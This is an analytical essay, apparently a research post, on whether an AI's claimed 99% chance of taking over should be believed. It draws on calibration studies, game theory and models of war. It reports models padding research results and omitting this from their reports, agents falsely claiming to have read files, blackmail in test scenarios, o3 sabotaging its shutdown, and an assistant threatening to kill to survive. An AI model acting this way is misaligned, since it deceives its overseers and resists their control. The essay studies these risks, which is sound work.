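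More searching helped when the world model was accurate enough. On a simpler task of pushing a block, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. With a second world model, a larger search solved 34 of the robot tasks instead of 27, though this could have been chance. A superintelligence would have a much better world model but would also search far harder, so we can't assume its estimates would be less biased.

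In other recent tests, almost all the errors were optimistic. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that plays the video game Pong. The program's world model overestimated its score by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000, and never underestimated it in 48 trials. In a task with a robot and a cube, the planner failed 23 times out of 30, and the world model had predicted success in 21 of those failures. Some of this comes from errors compounding, but if those errors were random, some predictions would be too low.

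In the same paper, the world model for a simulated humanoid robot was very accurate on average. The typical gap between predicted and actual performance was 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, across 1,691 clips. But in 23 of the 28 clips where the robot fell over, the world model predicted that it would stay up. An AI that checked only its average error could miss the failures that matter most to a 99% estimate.

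World models look much more reliable when nobody has optimised a plan against them. *WoVR+* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for robot control policies before training them inside the world model, and found a correlation of 0.97. The comparison covered only six combinations of task and policy, and a high correlation before such training is little evidence of how accurately the model predicts the success of plans that an AI chose because they did well in it.

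*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the problem is hard to eliminate. It defines a world model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. If policies can vary continuously, every imperfect world model is exploitable, except those that rank all policies correctly or treat them all as equal. The theorem doesn't establish how large these reversals are, and many could be trivial. A second result limits their size, but the limit grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon, so planning ten times as far ahead raises it about a hundredfold.

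Researchers can reduce exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual results when swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the program planned a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises rollouts in which the world model's predictions seem to be made up, much as the Bayesian correction marks down noisy estimates. This raised a robot policy's average success rate by 15 percentage points, to 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for a similar method. But the best penalty size varied between groups of tasks, and the researchers could discover this only by measuring success. An AI planning its first takeover attempt couldn't tune its penalty that way.

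### Would an ideal reasoner be immune?

Someone could object that the optimizer's curse only affects careless reasoners. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would estimate each plan's chance of success from everything it knew, including all thousand simulation results. It would choose a plan based on those same results, so it would learn nothing new by choosing. If it gave a plan a 62% chance before choosing it, 62% would still be the right estimate afterwards.

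An AI could compare any number of plans and still be calibrated on average, but only under demanding conditions. Its prior has to match how often such plans really work. It has to know how its estimates err, including how large the errors are for strange plans and which errors the plans share. The real world has to be among the possibilities it considers. It also has to do the calculation exactly, or know how far off its approximations might be.

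Commenters on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* disagreed about whether a superintelligence would come close. One hoped it would be better than people at judging its own state of knowledge. Another expected the problem to be about as serious as it is for humans, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it and a mind probably can't fully model itself. Both could be right, since a superintelligence might handle familiar uncertainties far better than people do and still leave out some possibilities. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly say of existing systems that models that estimate their own uncertainty are harder to exploit but don't fully solve the problem.

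An AI could do better than the one in the thousand-plans example without being an ideal reasoner. It could record the plans it chose in ordinary work, measure how far their real success rates fell short of its estimates, and discount new estimates accordingly. This could remove most of the bias for familiar kinds of work. But the discount would probably be too small for a plan to destroy humanity, because the AI's estimates would be noisier than in ordinary work.

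## How well AI systems predict their own success

To discount its own estimates, an AI needs a measure of how far they usually exceed its actual success rate. Researchers have measured this gap by asking language models for their probability of success on a task and then checking whether they succeeded. Most of these tests use programming tasks because software can check the results. In nearly all the tests, the models' estimates were much higher than their actual success rates.

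These models gave a percentage without running any rollouts. Their errors still matter for a simulated estimate of 99%, because the rollouts depend on an assumption about how well the AI carries out each step. If the AI overrates its own skill, its simulated version will succeed too often.

### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of realistic problems in large software projects. On average a solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and an attempt could take about 15 minutes. All three models now have stronger successors.

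One copy of a model tried to solve each task, and another copy estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the problem and the existing code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it could also examine the proposed solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
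| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini's first estimate was 99%, the same as that of the AI in our example, but Gemini solved 22 of the 100 tasks. Estimates of 99% for almost every task also can't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so every model would have scored better with an estimate of 50% every time.

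The models were also poor at distinguishing tasks they solved from tasks they failed. Given one solved task and one failed task chosen at random, a model that guesses will give the solved task the higher estimate half the time. GPT did so 62% of the time before the work and 58% afterwards, Claude 64% and 55%, and Gemini 53% and 51%. All three did slightly worse after seeing the finished solution, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the solution needed a technical name that the model might not be able to find. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw a sensible-looking solution, but that solution failed.

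Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

### Asking for bugs

The last column of the table shows the results when Kaddour and colleagues told the model that its job was to find problems in the solution, and asked for an estimate after it had looked, instead of asking whether the solution was correct.

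One task required a book catalogue to return an extra identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The solution failed, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

A prompt like this can improve calibration just by lowering all of a model's estimates. That seems to be all it did for GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. A fixed correction to the original estimates would have worked better. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on solved tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, so for these two the search may have produced some real information, though these differences could also be due to chance. All three models remained overconfident by 20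 to 40 points.

The prompt also made the models agree less often, but their shared predictions were more often correct. When asked the ordinary question before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they searched for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

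An AI could search its own plan for flaws in the same way. But the reviewer found the missing identifier because the faulty code was available to read, and a human response missing from the AI's world model would be harder to find.

### Faulty tests

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If a task's automatic checks reject correct solutions, a model that confidently predicts success may solve the task and still be marked wrong.

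This probably can't account for the whole gap. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were impossible to pass. GPT would then have solved 35 of the remaining 70 (50%), Gemini 31% and Claude 39%. Their average estimates, if unchanged, would still be 22 to 46 points too high. Some broken tasks have the opposite fault, because their checks cover too little and can accept a bad solution.

### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

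Overconfidence matters more when failure has consequences. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) examines how models use estimates of their own success. It covers Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. The researchers turned off the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering, because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before making its prediction.

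Next, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned a dollar for solving the task and lost a dollar for failing. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn about $4.50. Before each decision, the model could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences for each model.

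If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task, its expected profit from accepting is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1).

A model should accept whenever *p* is above 50%, unless it is risk-averse. If it estimates 70% when the real figure is 40%, it will calculate an average gain of 40 cents but actually lose an average of 20 cents. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, which made their decisions worse than they could have been.

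Only some models learned from their failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. But no model fully corrected its estimates. Even at the ninth contract, all of them predicted success more than half the time, though they could solve only half of the contracts.

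The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more selective, rather than by getting better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. For example, a model might estimate a 90% chance of success on tasks it solves 70% of the time, and a 70% chance on tasks it solves 30% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, it will earn nothing on average by accepting every task, but an average of 40 cents per contract by accepting only the tasks it rates at 90%. It can therefore earn more by learning how high an estimate should be before it accepts a task, even if its estimates remain just as inaccurate.

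An AI's choices after some experience can be better calibrated than its stated numbers. Someone assessing the 99% estimate could look at how the AI acted in the past when it reported 99% and had something to lose. If it often declined to act, it may not treat 99% as near certainty. However, Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence strongly predicted the models' decisions, which suggests that the numbers reflected something the models acted on.

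### Estimates during the work

A plan can survive mistakes if the AI notices them in time. Two experiments tested whether models can tell partway through a task that they will fail, and the results differ in an odd way.

Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection of software problems, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which made their estimates more informative at first, but their confidence later crept up on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Most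 of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at distinguishing success from failure as they worked, and several Sonnet models also improved after submitting an answer and reviewing it.

Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of each model read the record of the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which was below Claude's real success rate of 27%. But GPT's and Claude's confidence fell about as much on attempts that would succeed as on those that would fail, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve.

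The experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't say for certain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. One reason may be that the model doing the work made the estimates in the first experiment, while an observer made them in the second. If so, an AI that had started on a plan and a copy reviewing its records might change their estimates in opposite directions, and either could be wrong.

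OpenAI warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training. A model that has partly memorized a task has an advantage over an AI attempting something for the first time.

### Other kinds of task

Overconfidence also appears outside programming. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot and reported whether they had completed each task, while the simulator recorded whether they had. Every model that failed any trials reported success in some of the trials it failed, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude didn't fail any trials, so the study doesn't show whether it would recognise a failure on a harder task.

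*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, describes research in which chatbots did tasks that included answering trivia questions and predicting football results. Predicting a match requires knowledge of other people rather than of one's own abilities, and football seasons supply hundreds of results to learn from. Predicting the success of a takeover attempt would require both kinds of knowledge, and the AI could be well calibrated about one but not the other.

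### Reports that overstate the results

A model can also report more success than its own records support. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. After the researchers adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

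Both models reported better results than that. They had deliberately exploited the optimizer's curse by repeating nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look good. The records show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

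The models had information that they left out of their reports, so this isn't a failure of self-prediction. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, an AI's stated 99% can be less accurate than the estimate it could have given from its own records.

False reports of completed work seem to be common. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such claims, agents missed deliberately planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. If an AI said it had checked every step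 of a plan, looking at its logs would be a sensible precaution.

### Does calibration improve with capability?

An AI able to threaten humanity would be far more capable than the models in these experiments, so the trend matters more than any one model's score.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about AI systems' ability to predict their own success. Ackerman tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, in a game where the model could answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate. To do well, the model had to recognize when it was likely to be wrong, but it didn't have to state a percentage. The models showed a real but weak ability to do this, and newer and more capable models did better. The models also relied heavily on how difficult a question looked.

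On Barkan and colleagues' 1,140 tasks, stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident than weaker ones, and appeared to be better at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. More capable models tended to learn more from the contracts, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were no better than other models at judging their chances on the multi-step tasks.

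In a newer comparison, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested two small models against GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download. The models estimated their chance of success before starting computer tasks that they had to complete by typing commands. The table gives success rates on an easier and a harder set of tasks. Adding the reported overconfidence to each success rate gives the approximate average estimate.

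| Model | Easier tasks: solved | Easier tasks: estimated | Harder tasks: solved | Harder tasks: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, by 13 points on the easier tasks and 15 on the harder ones. But on the easier tasks, the three models' estimates were within about nine points of each other, while their success rates differed by 31. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training, was 16 points less overconfident than the original on these tasks, and 13 of those points came from solving more of them.

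The trend in calibration is hard to measure because a model's calibration can improve without the model getting better at predicting its own success. Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on every task. It is overconfident by 45 points if it can solve 35% of the tasks, perfectly calibrated if it can solve 80%, and underconfident if it can solve 95%. Neuronfeed reports that leading models' success rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a model that still gave GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% would now look slightly underconfident.

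On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was closer on another task, where it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so it had some ability to predict failure.

A fairer comparison matches the difficulty of the tasks to each model's ability. In the contract experiment, each model could solve about half of its tasks, and every model was still overconfident. Such tests are also more relevant to a takeover attempt, which would presumably be near the limit of what the AI could do.

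All this evidence may soon be out of date. Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models, and most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication (reported in Turner, 2026, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*). Kaddour and colleagues' paper is ten months old, and Barkan and colleagues' is a year old. GLM-5.2's results suggest that overconfidence hadn't vanished by October 2026, but none of these tests of stated probabilities includes the strongest systems of late 2026, which may be much better calibrated.

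### Training a model to predict failure

Developers can train models to be better calibrated. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step of a household text game how likely it was to complete the task. The training rewarded the model for completing the task and for giving estimates close to the outcome, as measured by the Brier score.

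Hathidara sorted the estimates into ten groups, from lowest to highest, and compared each group's average estimate with its actual success rate. The average gap fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the model did not become worse at the game.

The trained model mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. It could often predict from the first step that it would fail a task, but it had more trouble distinguishing successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task. In a related test on three recorded games, a simple formula based only on the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output predicted success about as well as the trained model's confidence, or better, in two of the games. The trained model did better than the formula in the third, an online shopping game.

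The training used 120 rounds of four tasks, with six attempts at each task, for 2,880 attempts in all. An AI could quickly gather that many results for household games or software repairs, but not for takeover attempts.

### Would a dangerous AI correct its own overconfidence?

Some people think these findings have little to do with dangerous AI. One participant in an online forum dispute argued that an AI worth fearing would notice after a few mistakes that it was overconfident and work out how to correct for it. The AI can do this easily by lowering its estimates. It would also be strange for an AI to succeed at a long series of difficult tasks, such as building a more powerful AI, while making the same obvious mistake throughout.

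Others replied that an AI doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous. They said that the most successful people are often not the best calibrated, and that an AI's developers might focus on abilities other than calibration. The first participant thought the point about successful people was mostly a selection effect, since people who take big risks become famous only if they win.

The participant who replied in most detail explained how an AI could correct its estimates, and where this would fail. For a familiar kind of question, such as what a patient's blood test will show, it could collect past cases, compare its estimates with the results and build a correction. But in some fields results are hard to obtain, and in others the AI might not notice that a certain type of case needs its own correction. It might also never have checked its calibration on a question that seemed unimportant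 until the world changed. The same participant gave perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of serious harm would learn from their mistakes much less efficiently than people do.

By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The participant who expected AIs to correct themselves was talking about overconfidence on every kind of task, and agreed that poor predictions were plausible where data were scarce. That is enough to cast doubt on the 99% figure. An AI could be very well calibrated in medicine, engineering and business and still be badly wrong about a war against humanity, because it would have had feedback on its mistakes only in the first three.

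The contract experiment partly supports each side. Some models changed their behaviour after only eight earlier contracts, the kind of rapid learning the optimistic participant expected. But no model lowered its stated estimates to the right level, even though the correction was simple and the feedback was clear. A much more capable AI would probably do better with the same feedback, but it would still need some feedback to learn from.

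Another participant added that easy problems don't always get fixed, and that AI companies have released models with faults simpler to correct than overconfidence. But companies have a commercial reason to fix overconfidence, since customers lose money when an agent takes on work it can't do.

### From programming to a takeover attempt

We can't correct the AI's 99% by subtracting the overconfidence measured on programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex was 38 points too confident after finishing its work, but nothing suggests that a superintelligence would be too confident by the same amount about whether it could destroy humanity. It could be more overconfident, less overconfident, or underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.5 was near the end of its tasks.

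The programming tasks took minutes and their outcome depended mainly on the model and the code, whereas a takeover attempt might take months and its outcome would depend on people trying to stop it. Programming tasks also come with automatic checks, but faults in SWE-bench Pro still made it hard to say how overconfident the models were. An AI's record on long, messy projects would be even harder to score, because people would disagree about whether some had succeeded.

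We would need to see about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than 1% of the time when it estimates a 99% chance of success, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A capable AI could produce such a record in a day of routine programming. But an AI that answers 99% to every question would have the same record if the work was easy for it, so excellent calibration on those 300 tasks would be almost no evidence that it can judge its chances on a hard one.

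A more useful record would include many projects that were new to the AI and that it often failed at, with its estimate written down before each one started. Some should involve people competing against it, as in business or strategy games. If the AI had rarely said 99% in such cases, and had almost always been right when it did, its 99% for a takeover attempt would deserve more attention than Gemini's 99% for its programming tasks. The AI would still be predicting its success against opponents with far more at stake than a competitor in a game.

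## Bluffing, bargaining and acting on a mistaken estimate

So far we have assumed that the AI believes its 99%. But it may say 99% to influence people who might shut it down or give in to its demands. It may also be repeating what a questioner pushed it to say. If it does believe the figure, it may act on it, so an honest mistake is dangerous too.

### Reasons to misreport

Political scientists have studied the same problem between countries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains that governments exaggerate their strength to win concessions or discourage challenges, and hide it when revealing it would expose a weakness or spoil a surprise attack. They may also hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

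An AI might claim a 99% chance of destroying humanity to avoid being switched off or to get more computing power. If it were really planning an attack, it would usually do better to say it had no chance, because people who heard 99% would start looking for the plan.

Some AI systems have already used threats in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes scenarios in which 16 models from several developers could protect their goals by doing harm. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one shutdown scenario. The models are older and the scenarios were invented, but the results show that an AI can use threats without anyone asking it to.

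### An answer produced by pressure

In early 2026 newspapers reported that an AI assistant had said it would kill a person to stay in existence. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus and had access to its owner's email and files. Mark Vos, an Australian security consultant, had questioned it for more than 15 hours. According to his account, Cyber Impact's *I Would Kill a Human Being to Exist*, he asked whether the assistant would kill to preserve itself, and it first answered that it didn't think so. Vos suggested that the real answer was yes, and it agreed. It then said so out loud when he told it to.

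Soon afterwards Vos asked the assistant to shut itself down, and it immediately did that too. When Vos pointed out the contradiction after a restart, the assistant replied that the threat may have been "words produced under conversational pressure". When Vos threatened to end it permanently, it said it had neither the means nor the will to hurt anyone. It added that this denial proved nothing, because it had already admitted it would lie to protect itself.

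The assistant's withdrawal is no better as evidence than its threat, since it produced both after Vos had made clear what seemed wrong with its previous answer. SlashGear's *AI Says It'll Kill To Survive* reports informal tests in which the ordinary versions of two other models said they would not kill to survive. Models without their safety training said, without being pressed, that they would.

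Critics told Vos that the assistant had just said what Vos wanted to hear. In *Addressing Questions About the AI Self-Preservation Research*, Vos accepts that language models tend to do this, but argues that it is a serious flaw in a system that can send emails and run programs. That is a good point about security, but the same tendency makes the threat weaker evidence of what the assistant would do, and Vos concedes that nobody knows whether it would have acted. Vos also sells this kind of testing, and the case concerns only one assistant. Its willingness to shut down may not have been stable either, because Vos's website lists an April 2026 press report that it had begun refusing shutdown commands.

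A model can act more or less dangerously than its statements suggest. Vos's assistant threatened to kill but shut down when asked. Vos also cites 2025 tests by the research group Palisade, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the process in 7 of 100 runs.

People who hear an AI say 99% can check for this kind of pressure fairly easily by asking again in new conversations, sometimes hinting that the answer should be high and sometimes low. If the figure swings between 99% and 5%, it reflects the questioning more than any simulation. If it stays at 99%, the questioning probably didn't produce it, but the AI could still be bluffing.

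### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker can say anything, true or false, and loses nothing directly by saying it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. In their model, the listener can learn more when the two have more similar interests.

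A speaker who has the same interests as the listener has no reason to lie. If the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. Suppose people would give more computing power to any AI that claimed a 99% chance of destroying them. Every AI that wanted computing power would then make the claim, including those with no chance at all, so people would learn nothing from it about an AI's strength.

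Between these extremes, listeners can believe a speaker about rough ranges but not exact figures. Suppose safety officials choose a level of precaution from 0 to 100 and want it to equal the AI's percentage chance of success. Before the AI speaks, they consider every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. The AI wants the level to be 10 points higher than the officials do, and both sides dislike large misses much more than small ones. If the officials believed exact figures, the AI would add 10 to its real figure.

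In this example the AI can credibly report only whether its chance is below or above 30%. The officials respond to "below" with a precaution level of 15 and to "above" with 65, the middle of each range. An AI whose chance is exactly 30% would like a level of 40, which is 25 points from both responses, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. An AI with a lower chance prefers "below", and one with a higher chance prefers "above". The officials should therefore treat a report of 99% as meaning only "above 30%". If the AI wanted them to be 25 or more points too cautious, they couldn't learn anything from its messages.

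Although this AI has fairly friendly motives, its exact figure is still not credible. The officials would also have to know how far its interests differ from theirs, and in practice they wouldn't know that.

### Claims that are hard to fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. An AI's code and run logs come close to this kind of disclosure, although inspecting them can't confirm that its world model is right.

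Fearon argues that a signal of strength is informative only if it is costly in a way that might deter a weaker party. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A government can sink costs by taking an expensive step in advance, such as moving troops. It can also tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that its voters would punish it for breaking.

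An AI could sink costs by spending heavily on preparations, but this would show only that it had resources and was willing to spend them. It could tie its hands by agreeing to lose computing power if it failed a test people set. A weak AI that knew it was weak would be reluctant to agree, but an overconfident one would agree gladly, so agreeing would be better evidence of sincerity than of strength. Passing a hard test would be more convincing, but each test covers only one ability.

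The best way for an AI to prove its estimate would be to show people its plan, but they could then start blocking the plan's steps. An AI that accurately estimates a 99% chance of success might therefore be unable to prove it without lowering that chance. People can learn little from its refusal to show the plan, because a bluffing AI would also refuse and could give the same excuse.

Even a threat that takes no effort to make can carry information if it provokes a dangerous reaction. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) makes this argument about governments, which sometimes make threats despite knowing that this changes how others see their intentions. If people shut down any AI that threatened them, few AIs would make threats for small gains, and one that still made a threat might be very confident, desperate or confused. Rewarding threats would lead to many more of them, and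 people would learn less from each. Trager also finds that war can start because a determined government chooses not to reveal its determination, so an AI that makes no threats could still be dangerous.

### Bargaining under the threat of war

Threats matter partly because two sides in a conflict can usually do better by making a deal than by fighting. Fearon's model of war shows why, and how disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal.

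Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10 from the damage. Both agree that the AI has a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to humanity. Any division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

Now suppose the AI says its chance is 90%, and people think it is 30%. If the AI believes its own figure, it expects fighting to be worth 90 − 10 = 80, so it demands at least 80. People expect fighting to be worth 70 − 10 = 60 to them, so they offer at most 40, and no division satisfies both sides.

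In general, if the AI puts its chance of winning at *a* and people put it at *h*, a deal that both prefer to war exists only if

*a* − *h* < cost of war to the AI + cost of war to humanity,

with everything measured in points out of 100. Here the two sides can disagree by up to 20 points. If a war would cost each side 40 instead of 10, they could disagree by up to 80, and the AI in the example would accept 50 while people would offer as much as 70. A more destructive war makes a deal possible despite a much larger disagreement, provided that both sides expect the destruction.

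The model assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over or compensate each other. An AI that wanted humanity dead as an end in itself might accept no compromise. But an AI that wanted only resources or safety from being switched off might be able to get them through a deal instead of by destroying humanity.

Fearon points out that two fully rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds. So if people think the AI's chance is 30% and the AI says 90%, they should consider whether it knows something they don't. Sharing the information would help both sides avoid a war, but each has a reason to lie about it or keep it secret.

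Russia and Japan failed to solve this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain their army could beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because they had no reason to believe it. The Russians refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

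Governments also dismiss true warnings as bluffs. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on German leaders, even though Russia meant it. People who assume that any AI threatening them is bluffing could make the same mistake.

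### Why an AI and humanity might disagree about the odds

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI and concludes that war would be fairly likely. He gives many reasons why the two sides would struggle to estimate the odds. Test scores don't convert into chances of winning a war, AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein also expects the AI and its opponents to reason about evidence differently, and some people to assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent, so the two sides' estimates could differ even though they face the same difficulties. Bluffing would also work better than usual because so little is known about an AI's real strength.

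Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, they might not trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 60% this year and will be 90% next year, and nearly all the value of the resources comes after that. Next year the AI will be able to insist on at least 80, leaving people with at most 20. Fighting now is worth 30 to them, so they may attack this year. The AI could promise to settle for less, but nobody could make it keep the promise. If it expects people to attack, it may strike first.

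Goldstein says a deal about an off switch has the same weakness. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes less powerful, and so less able to defend the rest of the agreement.

An announcement of 99% could set off this kind of war even if it were a bluff. People who believed the AI was already close to winning, and getting stronger, might think this was their last chance to stop it. They might attack an AI that was only trying to get more computing power.

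The model is less useful if the AI really can win 99% of the time. With the same war costs, the AI would then demand at least 89 of the 100, leaving people at most 11. If war cost the AI only 1, people could keep at most 2. For this reason, Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, and compares a conflict with a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on anthills.

### When a mistaken estimate leads to an attempt

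Suppose now that the AI sincerely believes its 99%. Whether it should attack also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Let *W* be the value that the AI places on winning, *L* the value of trying and losing, and *S* the value of leaving things as they are. If it thinks its chance of winning is *p*, an attempt has an expected value of *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. This is better than the status quo when

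*p* > (*S* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

If an AI values winning at 100, losing at 0 and the status quo at 60, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If its real chance is 40%, an attempt is worth 40 on average, so a well-calibrated AI would leave things as they are. An AI that estimated its chance at 99% would expect 99 and go ahead. The mistake would leave it 20 worse off on average and could kill people. Language models that could accept or refuse paid programming contracts made this kind of error on a small scale. Their choices were fairly sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

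The formula also implies that an AI will never attack if it values the status quo more than a victory, perhaps because it cares about people. The threshold is then above 100%, so no estimate of success, even a false 99%, can justify an attempt.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates the value of cooperating for an AI that people might shut down. The AI receives one unit of reward per time step while it runs, and values each step 1% less than the one before. A successful takeover is worth 99 units. Saklakov assumes that any takeover succeeds. If a takeover could instead fail, and failure led to immediate shutdown with no other penalty, we could calculate the chance of success the AI would need for a takeover to be worth more than cooperating.

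| Chance of shutdown per step if it cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed for an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | never worthwhile |
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

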